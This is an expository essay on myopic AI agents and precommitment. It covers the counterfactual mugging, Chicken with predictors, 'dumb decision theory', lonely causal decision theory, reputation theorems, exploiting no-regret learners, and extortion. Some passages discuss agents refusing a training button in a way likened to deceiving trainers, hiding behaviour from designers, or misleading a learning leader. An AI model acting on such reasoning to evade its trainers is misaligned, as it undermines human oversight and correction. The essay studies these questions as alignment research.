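In the counterfactual mugging puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, so an agent that considers only what its payment would cause refuses, while an agent that follows the best overall policy still pays.

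*Open Problems with Myopia* adapts the puzzle to episodes by giving the agent two buttons. STOP gives it +1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE gives it −1 and gives +10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that defers, and thinks its successor will defer with probability *r*, expects 10*r* − 1. This is more than the +1 from STOP only if *r* is above 0.2, so the agent lets a successor exist only in that case. An agent that would press STOP might therefore never have come into existence. Xu and Hubinger suggest that the agent might also be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist, and might defer for that reason.

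The payoffs make this argument weaker than it seems. If the agent expects its successor to defer, deferring increases its reward in the ordinary way and no mugging is involved. If everyone knows which episode is last, the agent in that episode has no successor to reward it and presses STOP. The agent before it foresees this and also stops, and so on back to the beginning. Without a reward from a successor, deferring secures only an existence with a payoff of −1, which an agent that counts only reward would not choose. The mugging works on an agent that also values existing for its own sake. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulation, it defers when existing is worth more than 2 to it, after subtracting the 1 it loses by deferring.

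### When the rival responds to a prediction

A short-sighted agent usually gains nothing from a bond because the rival responds too late for the agent to care. If the rival instead predicts what the agent will do and responds in advance, the agent can receive the payoff as soon as it acts.

The essay *Precommitments* illustrates this with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle. A driver offers to take a man stranded in the desert to the city if he promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can tell from the man's face whether he will keep his word, so he leaves behind a man who will see no point in paying once he is safe. Even a man with no concern for the future would sign an enforceable contract at the roadside, because the rescue is immediate and he doesn't care about the later payment. Without a contract, he needs to be someone who will pay on arrival.

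In Chicken, suppose the rival predicts the agent's action and best-responds before the agent chooses, but the agent can't see her move. A causal reasoner treats her move as fixed. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that game theorists do the same when they look for a Nash equilibrium. The agent therefore goes straight if it thinks she is less than 50 percent likely to do so, and swerves if it thinks she is more likely than that. If she predicts accurately, either expectation proves correct, and the agent gets 4 if it expected her to swerve and 1 if it expected her to go straight.

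An agent choosing a policy treats her move as dependent on that policy, because she predicts it. If her predictions are right with probability *k*, a policy of going straight earns 4 when she is right and 0 when she is wrong, or 4*k* on average. A policy of swerving earns 1 when she is right and 3 when she is wrong, or 3 − 2*k* on average. Going straight is better for any *k* above 1/2. At 90 percent accuracy, it earns 3.6 on average, against 1.2 for swerving. All of this reward arrives in the same encounter, so the calculation is the same at γ = 0 as at γ = 1.

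The gap between the two kinds of agent is wider if the rival moves first and the agent can see her move. If she goes straight, a causal reasoner swerves, since 1 is better than 0. The rival predicts this, so she goes straight. A policy chooser can adopt the rule of going straight whatever she does. If she predicts that, she swerves to avoid a crash, and the agent gets 4. If her predictions are right with probability *k*, this rule now earns 4*k* on average, while a policy of yielding whenever she goes straight earns 4 − 3*k*. The rule is therefore better once her accuracy exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent. Even at 90 percent accuracy, it ends in a crash one time in ten, when she wrongly expects the agent to yield.

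| | Rival's move hidden | Rival's move visible |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoner | 4 or 1, depending on what it expects | 1 |
| Policy chooser | 4 | 4 |

The figures in the table assume a perfect predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe an equivalent case of blackmail. A researcher can plant a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million within a day. He would lose the same amount if the virus went off, so he plants it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. A causal reasoner would pay once the virus was in place, and the researcher knows this, so he plants it. He never threatens an agent that would refuse.

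A causal reasoner that sees the rival going straight could still go straight itself if it suspected that it was the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, going straight makes the real rival swerve, and the real agent gets 4. If it isn't, going straight causes a crash, which is worth 0. Swerving is worth 1 in both cases. An agent that gives probability *h* to being the simulation therefore values going straight at 4*h*, and does so if *h* is above 1/4. However, the simulated agent has to count the real agent's reward as its own, and an agent that cares only about its own present step might not. The title of *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) raises the general question of whether a causal reasoner with suitable beliefs about its own position would follow the policy that looked best at the outset.

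Acting as if it had precommitted doesn't protect an agent from rivals that do the same. In a game of Chicken, two agents that each choose a policy of going straight, expecting the other to predict this and swerve, will crash even if neither cares about the future, as in Kokotajlo's commitment races.

### Dumb decision theory

Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button, because refusing to press resembles deceiving one's trainers. An agent with γ = 0 might refuse for any of the reasons above, so they propose limiting how it reasons as well as how far ahead it looks. They call the result "dumb decision theory". An agent that follows it would

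- defect against copies of itself, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a second, open box behind;
- pretend to accept deals that rest on such reasoning and then try to go back on them, so that it can't precommit;
- never doubt which agent it is;
- refuse counterfactual muggings;
- never rewrite itself to reason differently, or build other agents that do.

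"Precommit" here means holding to a choice by resolve alone. In a comment on *Precommitments*, its author says that causal decision theory is "basically unable to precommit at all", which is true in this sense. A causal reasoner can still bind itself with a bet, as Schelling's house buyer does. Once the buyer has bet that he won't exceed his limit, keeping to it is his best choice, so it takes no resolve. A far-sighted agent that always breaks unenforceable promises could still sign a contract with penalties.

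Causal decision theory meets the requirements about copies, deals and muggings, and may meet the one about knowing which agent it is. It fails the requirement that the agent never rewrite itself. A causal reasoner that expects to face good predictors can see that it will do worse than a policy chooser. Changing its own code before the predictors make their predictions would change what they predict, so it has an ordinary causal reason to do so.

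According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a causal reasoner that could change itself would stop using causal decision theory for future problems but keep using it for any already under way, because it can influence only predictions that have not yet been made. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that it can be rational for an agent's choices to be inconsistent over time. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a programmer can change an agent after someone has copied it but before it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Causal reasoning favors programming the agent to defect, since the change can no longer affect the copy.

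An agent has this motive to rewrite itself only if it values later outcomes. In the visible version of predictor Chicken, becoming stubborn raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. If the rewrite lowers its payoff by *c* now and the encounter comes one step later, rewriting is worthwhile only if 3γ exceeds *c*. If *c* is 1, γ must be above 1/3. An agent with γ = 0 refuses for any positive *c*, so it meets the requirement that plain causal decision theory does not meet. If *c* is 0, the agent is indifferent, and nothing in its reasoning prevents an accidental change.

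An agent that cares only about the current episode can still have a motive to precommit. If the rewrite, the prediction and the encounter all happen in that episode, and the agent doesn't discount within it, the agent will rewrite itself whenever doing so loses it less than 3. Limiting the agent's concern to one episode removes the motive only for encounters in later episodes. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* doubts that designers can guarantee even that, because long-term values seem likely to dominate as an agent reasons for longer.

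### Ignoring one's influence on others

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT), a change to causal decision theory that removes the motive for commitment whatever the agent's discount factor. The agent has a causal model, which maps how events influence one another and labels the events that are agents' decisions. When it chooses an action, it cuts every link through which that action would influence another agent's decision or one of its own later decisions. It treats those decisions as though they depended on its prior expectation of what it would do, not on what it actually does.

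A bond works by influencing the rival's decision, so an LCDT agent sees no benefit in one. Suppose the agent thinks that the other driver will go straight with probability 1/2. Throwing out the steering wheel won't change that estimate, so the agent expects a payoff of 2 with or without the wheel, and any cost makes the bond a loss. This holds at γ = 0.99 as well as at γ = 0. The agent also sees no point in binding its later self or rewriting its own code. It can still respond to what others have done, and will swerve if it sees that the other driver has no steering wheel, which makes it a coward that never bullies, in Kokotajlo's terms.

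The cuts have to be complete, because a variant that cuts links only after they pass through one other decision rewrites itself in almost every test problem where it can.

LCDT also makes an agent much less useful. An LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it", because it doesn't believe that the request will influence the person. If a person supplies its reward, it is indifferent between all its actions. One commenter on the proposal says it would leave an agent with a "hugely impaired planning ability" on ordinary tasks that take many steps. The degree of impairment depends on what the agent expects its later self to do. If it strongly expects to keep working on a factory, it can start building today, provided that no other agent's decision comes between the work and the result.

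Another commenter argues that the agent's model of the world is incoherent. Suppose it is deciding whether to burn someone's kite. The agent knows that burning the kite would destroy it, but must also assume that this won't affect whether the owner flies it, so it predicts that the owner will go on flying a kite that doesn't exist. The proposal's defenders accept this. They intend LCDT for agents that imitate a person or an idealised adviser, which requires predicting others but not influencing them. They also argue that an LCDT agent sees no benefit in hiding its behavior, so if it behaves badly it will do so openly during training, and its designers can correct it.

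LCDT rules out commitments only if the agent's model correctly labels which things are agents. If the model treats a rival's pricing software as machinery rather than an agent, the agent will see that a binding offer changes the price and will have the usual reason to make one. A rival could also run a thousand simulations of the agent and have a simple program, which the model wouldn't count as an agent, reward them for some action. If the agent thinks it may be one of the simulations, it has a reason to take that action, even with every link from its decision to other agents cut.

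### Whether training would remove such reasoning

Pressing the button adds 1 to the episode's reward whether or not the previous agent pressed, so myopic training should favor pressing every time. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes this argument about policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when more reward follows it. He expects them to push reward-seeking agents to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, refuse counterfactual muggings and refuse to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, if training includes similar situations.

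The same methods give a mixed result in Chicken against a rival who knows how often the agent goes straight but whose move is hidden. If the agent goes straight more than half the time, the rival swerves. Going straight then earns 4 and swerving earns 3, so training makes going straight more common. If the agent goes straight less than half the time, the rival goes straight. Swerving then earns 1 and going straight earns 0, so training makes swerving more common. The agent ends up with 4 or 1 depending on how often it went straight at the start, much like a causal reasoner whose result depends on what it expects.

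Training that compares whole policies has a different result. Over a hundred episodes, an agent that always presses the button gains 100 and loses 990, for a total of −890, while an agent that always refrains gets 0. If designers keep whichever of several agents has the highest total, as in population-based training, they will keep the one that refrains. This selection can therefore produce an agent that acts as if it had made a deal with its successors, even if the rest of its training credits actions only with reward from the same episode.

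The commenter's argument also does not apply to trades that do not reduce the agent's reward. An agent may refrain because its own press might harm it within the episode, as in the step-1,000 version. That agent may be right about how to earn the most reward, and training would then reinforce its caution.

Training may also never test a disposition that works by deterring others. Suppose that in the visible version of predictor Chicken, the agent swerves only one time in ten when the rival goes straight. The rival then swerves, because swerving earns her 1 and going straight would earn her 0.4 on average. Since the agent never meets a rival who goes straight, it never loses reward by refusing to yield, and training has nothing to correct. If the rival sometimes mispredicts and goes straight anyway, the agent will earn 1 in those encounters by swerving and 0 by crashing, so training will gradually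 teach it to yield. Once it yields more than a quarter of the time, the rival does better by going straight, and the agent soon learns to swerve every time.

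## Theorems about short-sighted players facing a committed rival

An agent that never precommits can still face rivals who have, or who act as if they had. Often it can't inspect the commitment and must judge by the rival's past behavior. Game theorists have worked out how much a patient player can gain in this situation from opponents who consider one round at a time, and from opponents who learn by trial and error.

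### A reputation for going straight

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows everything the long-lived player has done before. The opponents believe there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that the long-lived player is a commitment type, which takes its Stackelberg action in every round. Fudenberg and Levine proved that a long-lived player who is free to choose its actions earns at least a certain amount in every Nash equilibrium, and that this amount approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the player's discount factor approaches 1.

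Manea points out in *Reputation* that one very impatient player can replace the whole series of opponents. The theorem therefore applies to a single AI agent with γ = 0 that has a record of earlier encounters.

In Chicken, where the Stackelberg payoff is 4, the proof is short. Suppose a patient driver goes straight in every round, and his opponents start out believing there is a 1 in 100 chance that he is bound to do so. The break-even probability is 1/2, so an opponent resists only if she thinks the probability that he will go straight is at most 1/2. Each time he goes straight, Bayes' rule divides the belief that he is bound by the probability she had given to his going straight. If she resisted, that probability was at most 1/2, so the belief at least doubles. In the other rounds the belief can't fall.

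Six rounds of resistance raise the belief from 0.01 to at least 0.64. The next opponent then expects him to go straight with probability at least 0.64, so she swerves. Opponents therefore resist in at most six rounds, and the patient driver gets 0 in those rounds and 4 in all the others. In the worst case for him, the six rounds come first, and his discounted average payoff is 4γ⁶, or about 3.77 at γ = 0.99. Since he can always earn at least this by imitating a bound driver, no equilibrium can give him less. An opponent who yields gets 1, compared with 2 in the random equilibrium, and one who resists gets 0.

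Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives the general form. If opponents respond as the patient player wants whenever they think he is at least *q* likely to play his Stackelberg action, they fail to do so in at most log μ / log *q* rounds, where μ is the probability they initially assign to his being committed to that action. This limit grows only logarithmically as μ shrinks, so μ can be tiny. If μ is one in a million, opponents in Chicken resist at most 19 times, and the patient driver still gets at least 3.30 at γ = 0.99 and 3.92 at γ = 0.999.

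The guarantee depends much more on the driver's own patience. At γ = 0.9 the guarantee is 2.13, barely above the 2 he gets in the random equilibrium. When γ is below about 0.79, it is less than the 1 he could get by always swerving. If he counts every reward in a fixed episode equally, his guaranteed average is 1.6 in an episode of ten encounters and 3.76 in one of a hundred. An agent trained on single episodes could therefore benefit from a reputation if it met the same short-sighted opponents often enough within an episode.

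The approaching end of an episode need not undermine this. In the classic puzzle Wolitzky describes, a shop faces a known number of would-be competitors, one after another. Fighting a competitor who enters costs the shop 1, tolerating one costs nothing, and keeping one out is worth more than 1. Fighting the last competitor is pointless, so everyone expects the shop to tolerate her. But then fighting the second-to-last deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, so all of them enter. Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1982 that this conclusion fails if competitors give any positive probability to the shop being one that always fights. They then stay out until a final stretch whose length doesn't depend on how many competitors there are.

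Opponents only have to believe that the patient player will keep acting as he has, not that he is bound to. In Chicken he has every reason to keep going straight, because his payoff of 4 when the other driver swerves is the highest in the game. With many other reputations, he would gain in the short run by acting differently. A seller known for quality could save money by cutting it, and Wolitzky reports a theorem that reputations like this eventually disappear if others observe the player's actions imperfectly. Li and Pei's *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2021) examines how often a patient player gives in to this kind of temptation. Its results exclude Chicken because going straight is already the best reply to a driver who swerves. A reputation for bullying can therefore be easier to sustain than one for good service.

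However, according to *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), a player may not last long enough to earn a reputation if other players' actions can remove it from the game for good, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank. Suppose each crash has a 20 percent chance of removing the patient driver from the game. His chance of surviving six crashes is only 26 percent, and his guarantee at γ = 0.99 falls from 3.77 to 0.99, so he would be no worse off swerving every time.

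### How much the opponents must remember

Levine and Fudenberg's opponents know the whole history, but people and programs often have much shorter records. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2023) studied a patient seller whose customers each buy once. They see only how many times he took each action in the last *K* rounds, not the order of those actions or how long he has been in business. Pei proved that the seller gets approximately his commitment payoff in every equilibrium for any *K* of at least 1.

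His argument assumes that the seller always saves by making less effort, but saves less when customers trust him. If he gains by rebuilding a lost reputation while customers distrust him, he can't also gain by throwing away a good one while they trust him. He therefore shirks after a clean record in at most one round of the whole game, so a customer who sees a clean record has good reason to trust him.

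Chicken doesn't meet this assumption. Going straight gives a higher payoff than swerving against a driver who swerves and a lower one against a driver who goes straight, so neither action always gives the higher payoff. Even in games closer to Pei's, the result depends on what the short-run players see of past play. Pei cites his own earlier model, in which each short-run player sees the patient player's last *K* actions in order and what at least one earlier short-run player did. That model has an equilibrium in which the patient player gets only the lowest payoff the others can hold him to.

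Customers in Pei's model benefit from the seller's reputation, and a short memory can help them. Suppose a customer who trusts the seller earns 1 if he works hard and −0.5 if he shirks, while one who doesn't trust him earns 0.5 if he works hard and 0 if he shirks. She trusts him as long as she thinks the chance that he will shirk is below one half. If customers see the last ten rounds and the seller shirks once in every ten, a customer who sees that he shirked once puts the chance that he will shirk again at about 10 percent and still trusts him. No customer punishes him, so he keeps shirking. If customers see only the last round, the customer who comes after he shirks sees nothing else, and she has reason not to trust him. Pei found that customers do nearly as well as possible in every equilibrium if and only if *K*, the number of past rounds they see, is below a certain cutoff.

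### Opponents who look ahead

An opponent who cares about later rounds may resist even when she is sure that the patient driver will go straight this time. Suppose she thinks that one act of resistance will make him give way for good with probability *x*, and that otherwise he will never give way. Yielding earns her 1 in every round. Resisting loses her that 1 now and, if it works, adds 3 in every later round. She therefore resists if *x* exceeds (1 − γ)/(3γ), which is 1 in 3 at γ = 0.5 and less than 4 percent at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0, she yields whatever the value of *x*.

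Lecture slides from Northwestern University (2021) conclude that, in general, a more patient opponent makes more equilibria possible, and so makes a reputation harder to build. According to *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, the payoff a player can guarantee itself against a long-lived opponent is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's bound. One reason, Wolitzky explains, is that a far-sighted opponent may suspect that her rival will take his Stackelberg action only until she gives him what he wants, and will then turn on her. He can't disprove this by repeating the action, because the situation she fears has never arisen.

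Two equally patient players can both do badly even when they want the same thing. In one of Wolitzky's examples, each player gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each may be of a type that always chooses B. Yet in some equilibria, both earn almost nothing.

Foresight protects an opponent less in Chicken than in most games. When the patient driver goes straight, his opponent can get at most 1, and no other move of his would be worse for her, so she need not fear that he will switch after she yields. Wolitzky reports that in games with this feature, a player who is much more patient than his opponent can still get his Stackelberg payoff, even though she looks ahead. In Chicken, a driver's protection comes from being roughly as patient as her rival.

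### Players that learn from experience

The opponents so far reason about whether their rival is bound. Many programs simply try actions and favor those that have given high payoffs. A standard measure of their performance is regret, which is what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds minus what the program actually earned. A no-regret learner is a program whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

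Such a learner counts every round equally, so it isn't short-sighted in the sense of having a low γ. But regret is calculated with the rival's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival would have given way if the learner had resisted longer.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked what a player who knows this, whom they call the optimizer, can gain. In Chicken, the optimizer can go straight every time. Whenever the learner also goes straight, they crash and the learner gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by swerving, so its regret equals the number of crashes. If its regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, the optimizer averages at least 3.96 per round and the learner averages close to 1. The learner still has no regret by the usual measure, because no single action averages more than 1 against a rival who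 always goes straight.

Deng and colleagues proved the general result that the optimizer can get an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The optimizer slightly alters its Stackelberg strategy so that the response it wants becomes strictly the learner's best one. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner chooses such responses in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, the optimizer gains nothing extra from this method, because its Stackelberg payoff is no higher than its ordinary equilibrium payoff.

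#### Earning more than the Stackelberg payoff

Against some learners, the optimizer can do even better by changing its play partway through. Deng and colleagues give an example like the one below, where the first number is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's. (The 0.01 stands for a small positive number.)

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
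| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner does better by playing Middle, and the optimizer gets −2. The most the optimizer can get by committing is 0.

Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, so the learner settles on Left. By then Left has a total of 5, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round and falls below Right almost at once, while Middle gains 1 per round and needs all 500 remaining rounds to catch up with Right. The learner therefore plays Right nearly to the end, and the optimizer collects about 990, an average of almost 1 per round over the whole game.

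Deng and colleagues call learners that follow past totals in this way "mean-based", and several widely used no-regret methods are mean-based. They also identify a stronger standard that prevents the trick. A learner has no swap regret if it could not have done noticeably better by replacing any one of its actions with another in all the rounds where it took that action. The learner in the example fails this test because the optimizer was playing Bottom in the rounds when the learner played Right, so Middle would have earned the learner 1 each time instead of 0.

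Against a learner with no swap regret, the optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff. Over the rounds in which such a learner plays a given action, that action is close to a best response to the optimizer's average play. The optimizer therefore gets about what it would by committing to that average play, and the Stackelberg payoff is the most that any commitment can bring. If the learner has only two actions, having no regret implies having no swap regret, so the optimizer can beat its Stackelberg payoff against a no-regret learner only when the learner has at least three actions.

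This stronger standard still doesn't protect the learner from the original commitment. In Chicken, a learner with no swap regret swerves and gets 1, while the optimizer gets 4. To resist, the learner would have to keep going straight and lose 1 each time, which any no-regret guarantee rules out.

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which the learner commits first by announcing its whole learning algorithm. The opponent then chooses the sequence of moves that maximizes its own payoff. The paper shows how to compute the best no-regret algorithm to announce, even if the learner has only a probability distribution over the opponent's payoffs. In effect, the learner offers the opponent a particular pattern of joint play and switches to no-swap-regret learning if the opponent departs from it.

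In Chicken, this fallback is too weak to make the opponent accept an offer that both drivers swerve. Accepting gives the opponent 3, but always going straight gives it close to 4, because the fallback learner soon swerves. A learner without the no-regret requirement could announce that it will always go straight, and its opponent would swerve. The two sides would then race to announce first.

### Limits on steering a learner

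The optimizer loses some of its advantage when it faces several learners at once. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each get 1 if they coordinate in either of two ways, but the optimizer gets 1 from the first way and 0 from the second. Its Stackelberg payoff is 1, but no-regret learners that start out coordinating the second way can keep doing so forever, leaving the optimizer with 0. In another example, the learners cycle through three combinations of actions and the optimizer averages −1/3, although its Stackelberg payoff is 0 even if the learners choose the equilibrium it likes least. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee that holds however the learners coordinate, provided they have no regret of the stronger, action-by-action kind.

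The optimizer may also not know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in those payoffs. Whatever method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner leaves it short of its Stackelberg payoff by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. The optimizer therefore needs to know something about how the learner updates. The paper shows that it can succeed, for example, if the learner has only two actions and each of its adjustments raises its payoff. The optimizer spends a small share of the rounds estimating the learner's payoffs and then commits, leaving a margin for error.

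The optimizer's best strategy can also be hard to compute. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) assume that the optimizer knows both players' payoffs and exactly how the learner will respond. They prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can always find moves that earn within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible payoff against a mean-based learner. The result holds even if the optimizer may randomise in every round. An earlier proof covered only one family of learning methods and optimizers that didn't randomise.

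This limits the extra profit from sequences like the one in the table, but a bully may not need that profit. The best fixed commitment in a one-shot game is easy to compute, and in Chicken the bully only has to go straight. The hard cases are also games with many actions, constructed to encode a difficult problem about networks, so the theorem doesn't rule out steering learners well in small or simple games.

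### Misleading a leader that is still learning

A follower that looks ahead can exploit the leader's ignorance of its payoffs. Suppose a seller sets a price each round for something worth 10 to a buyer, but doesn't know that figure. A buyer with γ = 0 accepts a price of 8 because it gains 2. The seller learns that the item is worth at least 8 and can try 9 next, then 9.50, until the buyer gains almost nothing. Every response reveals the buyer's true preference, because the buyer has no reason to respond otherwise.

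A patient buyer might refuse a price of 8. If one refusal persuades the seller to charge 4 from then on, the buyer loses 2 now and gains an extra 4 in every later round. Refusing is worthwhile if 4γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 2, which is true for any γ above 1/3.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues study this problem in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. They note that a leader can easily learn its best commitment against followers that always best-respond, but that patient followers may mislead it to get better treatment later. They propose that the leader wait before using what it observes. A follower that discounts the future won't depart far from its best response if any benefit from doing so comes after its effective horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds. In the example, a buyer with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of 10 rounds. If the seller waits 29 rounds before acting on a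 refusal, the later gains are worth only 1.88 to the buyer, so it accepts the price of 8.

Delay therefore makes a patient follower behave towards the leader much like a short-sighted one. The leader does not need to delay if the follower really is short-sighted.

### Harmful and harmless commitments

A short-sighted player who responds to a rival's commitment can gain or lose, depending on the commitment. The customers in Pei's model gain when the seller is bound to make an effort, but a driver in Chicken loses when the other driver is committed to going straight.

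Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, distinguish threats from promises. A successful threat is never carried out, whereas a promise works because the other side expects it to be kept. In one of their games, both players get 2 if neither can commit. If the column player can commit to a threat that would leave both with 0, the row player switches to another action, which lowers the row player's payoff to 1 and raises the column player's to 3.

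*Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion and trade by comparison with a default, such as what each party would do if it pursued its own interests. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default. An extortionist threatens to leave the other party worse off than the default unless it hands something over. The default is sometimes hard to determine. If a selfish person would by default walk past an accident, a law that punishes people for not helping counts as extortion, although most people gain from it.

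The default matters in Chicken too. A rival's commitment to go straight harms a driver who would otherwise have chosen at random, but not one who would have swerved anyway.

### Threats that land after the horizon

A short-sighted agent is immune to some of a rival's harmful commitments. Suppose a rival commits to making the agent lose 10 in the next episode unless it gives up 1 now. An agent that counts only reward from the current episode refuses, because giving in loses it 1 and refusing loses it nothing. An agent that instead discounts reward by a factor of γ per step gives in if the threatened loss is close enough, which means up to 3 steps later at γ = 0.5 and up to 21 steps later at γ = 0.9.

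A rival that knows the agent's horizon gains nothing by making such a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that threats to act in the distant future are hard to make credible in any case, partly because the threatener can't show resolve by carrying out a small part of the threat straight away.

The agent's immunity to the threat may not protect its owner. A rival that misjudges the agent's horizon may make the threat anyway, and may carry it out to build a reputation with others. The owner then loses 10 when paying 1 would have prevented it. If the rival carries out unmet threats with probability *s*, the owner loses 10*s* on average when the agent refuses, so paying is better for the owner once *s* exceeds 10 percent, unless it encourages further demands. The agent ignores all of this, and it would also turn down a harmless offer to pay 1 now and receive 10 in the next episode,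 losing its owner a net gain of 9.

A threat works better on a short-sighted agent than on a patient one if the penalty would fall within the short-sighted agent's horizon. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in encourages others to make threats, so yielding can cost much more than the sum demanded. Suppose someone threatens to destroy $3,000 of an agent's money unless it hands over $1,000, and paying will bring three more demands of $1,000 in later episodes. A patient agent refuses, because paying would cost it $4,000 in total. A short-sighted agent counts only the first $1,000, so it pays. The rival usually chooses when the penalty falls, so it can often get around the short-sighted agent's immunity to distant penalties by threatening something it can do today.

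A short-sighted agent also gets little use from counterthreats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case where Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Alice is sure that he would use it, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500. But once she has pressed her button, all Bob would get from pressing his is another $1,000 loss. If he considers just the immediate effects, he won't press it, and if Alice knows this, she can ignore his counterthreat.

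### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Some people who work on decision theory think that sensible agents can escape commitment races by refusing unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two agents have to divide 10, and one commits to taking 6. If the other agent rejects the demand, both get nothing. The other agent considers 5 a fair share, so it accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than 5 on average, so the first agent would have done better to ask for a fair split. Accepting any demand *d* above 5 with a probability slightly below 5/*d* has the same effect. Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because the refusals depend only on the size of the demand.

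An agent that sometimes refuses unfair demands earns less on average whenever it meets one. Against a demand for 6, always accepting earns it 4, while accepting five times in six earns it about 3.33 on average. The agent makes up the loss only if the policy leads the other side to demand less, either by predicting the policy or by learning about it over several rounds.

For an agent that judges each round alone, the policy only brings a loss. Once the rival has demanded 6, accepting gives the agent 4 and refusing gives it 0, so it accepts. It would also accept 1, and a rival that knows this will demand 9. With a longer horizon, the policy can be worth following. If the rival would keep demanding 6 from an agent that always accepted, but would drop to 5 after one round of meeting the policy, the agent loses 0.67 now and gains 1 in every later round. This is worthwhile at any γ above 0.4. If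 the rival would otherwise have demanded 9 from the next round on, γ only has to exceed 1/7.

The equivalent rule in Chicken is to swerve if the other driver swerves, and to swerve slightly less than three times in four if the other driver visibly commits to going straight. Committing then earns that driver slightly less than the 3 from swerving. If the patient driver's opponents followed this rule, he would also no longer profit from a reputation, but each opponent would give up about 0.25 on average in her own round, and the benefit would go to later opponents. An opponent who cares only about her own round won't do this, however much the opponents would gain overall.

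The policy has a weakness even among agents that look ahead. It removes the rival's profit but can't force the rival to respond, and a rival that bound itself before learning about the policy may be unable to back down. The two sides may also follow different fairness rules, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two AGIs. If one side sincerely regards 6 as its fair share and the other regards 5 as fair, the first asks for 6 and the second refuses about one time in six. On average they get 5 and 3.33, wasting about 1.67 of the 10 available. If the second side refused every demand above 5, they would waste all 10.

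## Training experiments: binding oneself and exploiting short-sighted learners

The theorems describe what a player can gain by committing, but a learning agent must also learn to commit by trial and error. Some researchers have given agents a way to bind themselves and recorded whether they learn to use it. Others have trained one agent to influence a rival that is still learning. That agent can commit only by repeatedly acting in a way the rival can learn to expect.

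### Commitment without foresight

In evolutionary models, agents follow fixed strategies instead of planning or learning, and strategies that earn more become more common. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, modelled two firms that each choose between a high-benefit and a low-benefit technology and do better if they choose differently. Before choosing, a firm can pay a small cost to propose which technology each will take. A firm that accepts the proposal and then breaks it must compensate the other. Some firms always refuse such deals, and others accept them and then cheat.

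Suppose the better technology is worth 4 to a firm whose rival takes the other one. The other technology is worth 2 to the rival, and proposing a deal costs 0.5. A proposer that wants the better technology can offer its rival 0.75, which leaves each firm with 2.75. Ogbo and colleagues found that whether proposing deals is a viable strategy depends strongly on how severely the firms compete and on how the deal divides the benefit.

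They also report that in earlier models of the Prisoner's Dilemma, commitments promoted cooperation only if the penalty for breach was large enough and the benefit justified the cost of arranging them. In the version used in several later experiments, for example, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. An agent that breaks a deal to cooperate gains 1, so the penalty has to exceed 1. If both keep the deal, each gets 1 more than from mutual defection, so arranging it must cost the proposer less than 1.

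Selection acts on the payoff from the whole interaction, after the other side has responded. Strategies that give up some payoff to arrange a deal can therefore spread even among agents with no foresight. Similarly, selection among whole policies can favor an agent that does not press the button.

### Contracts that transfer reward

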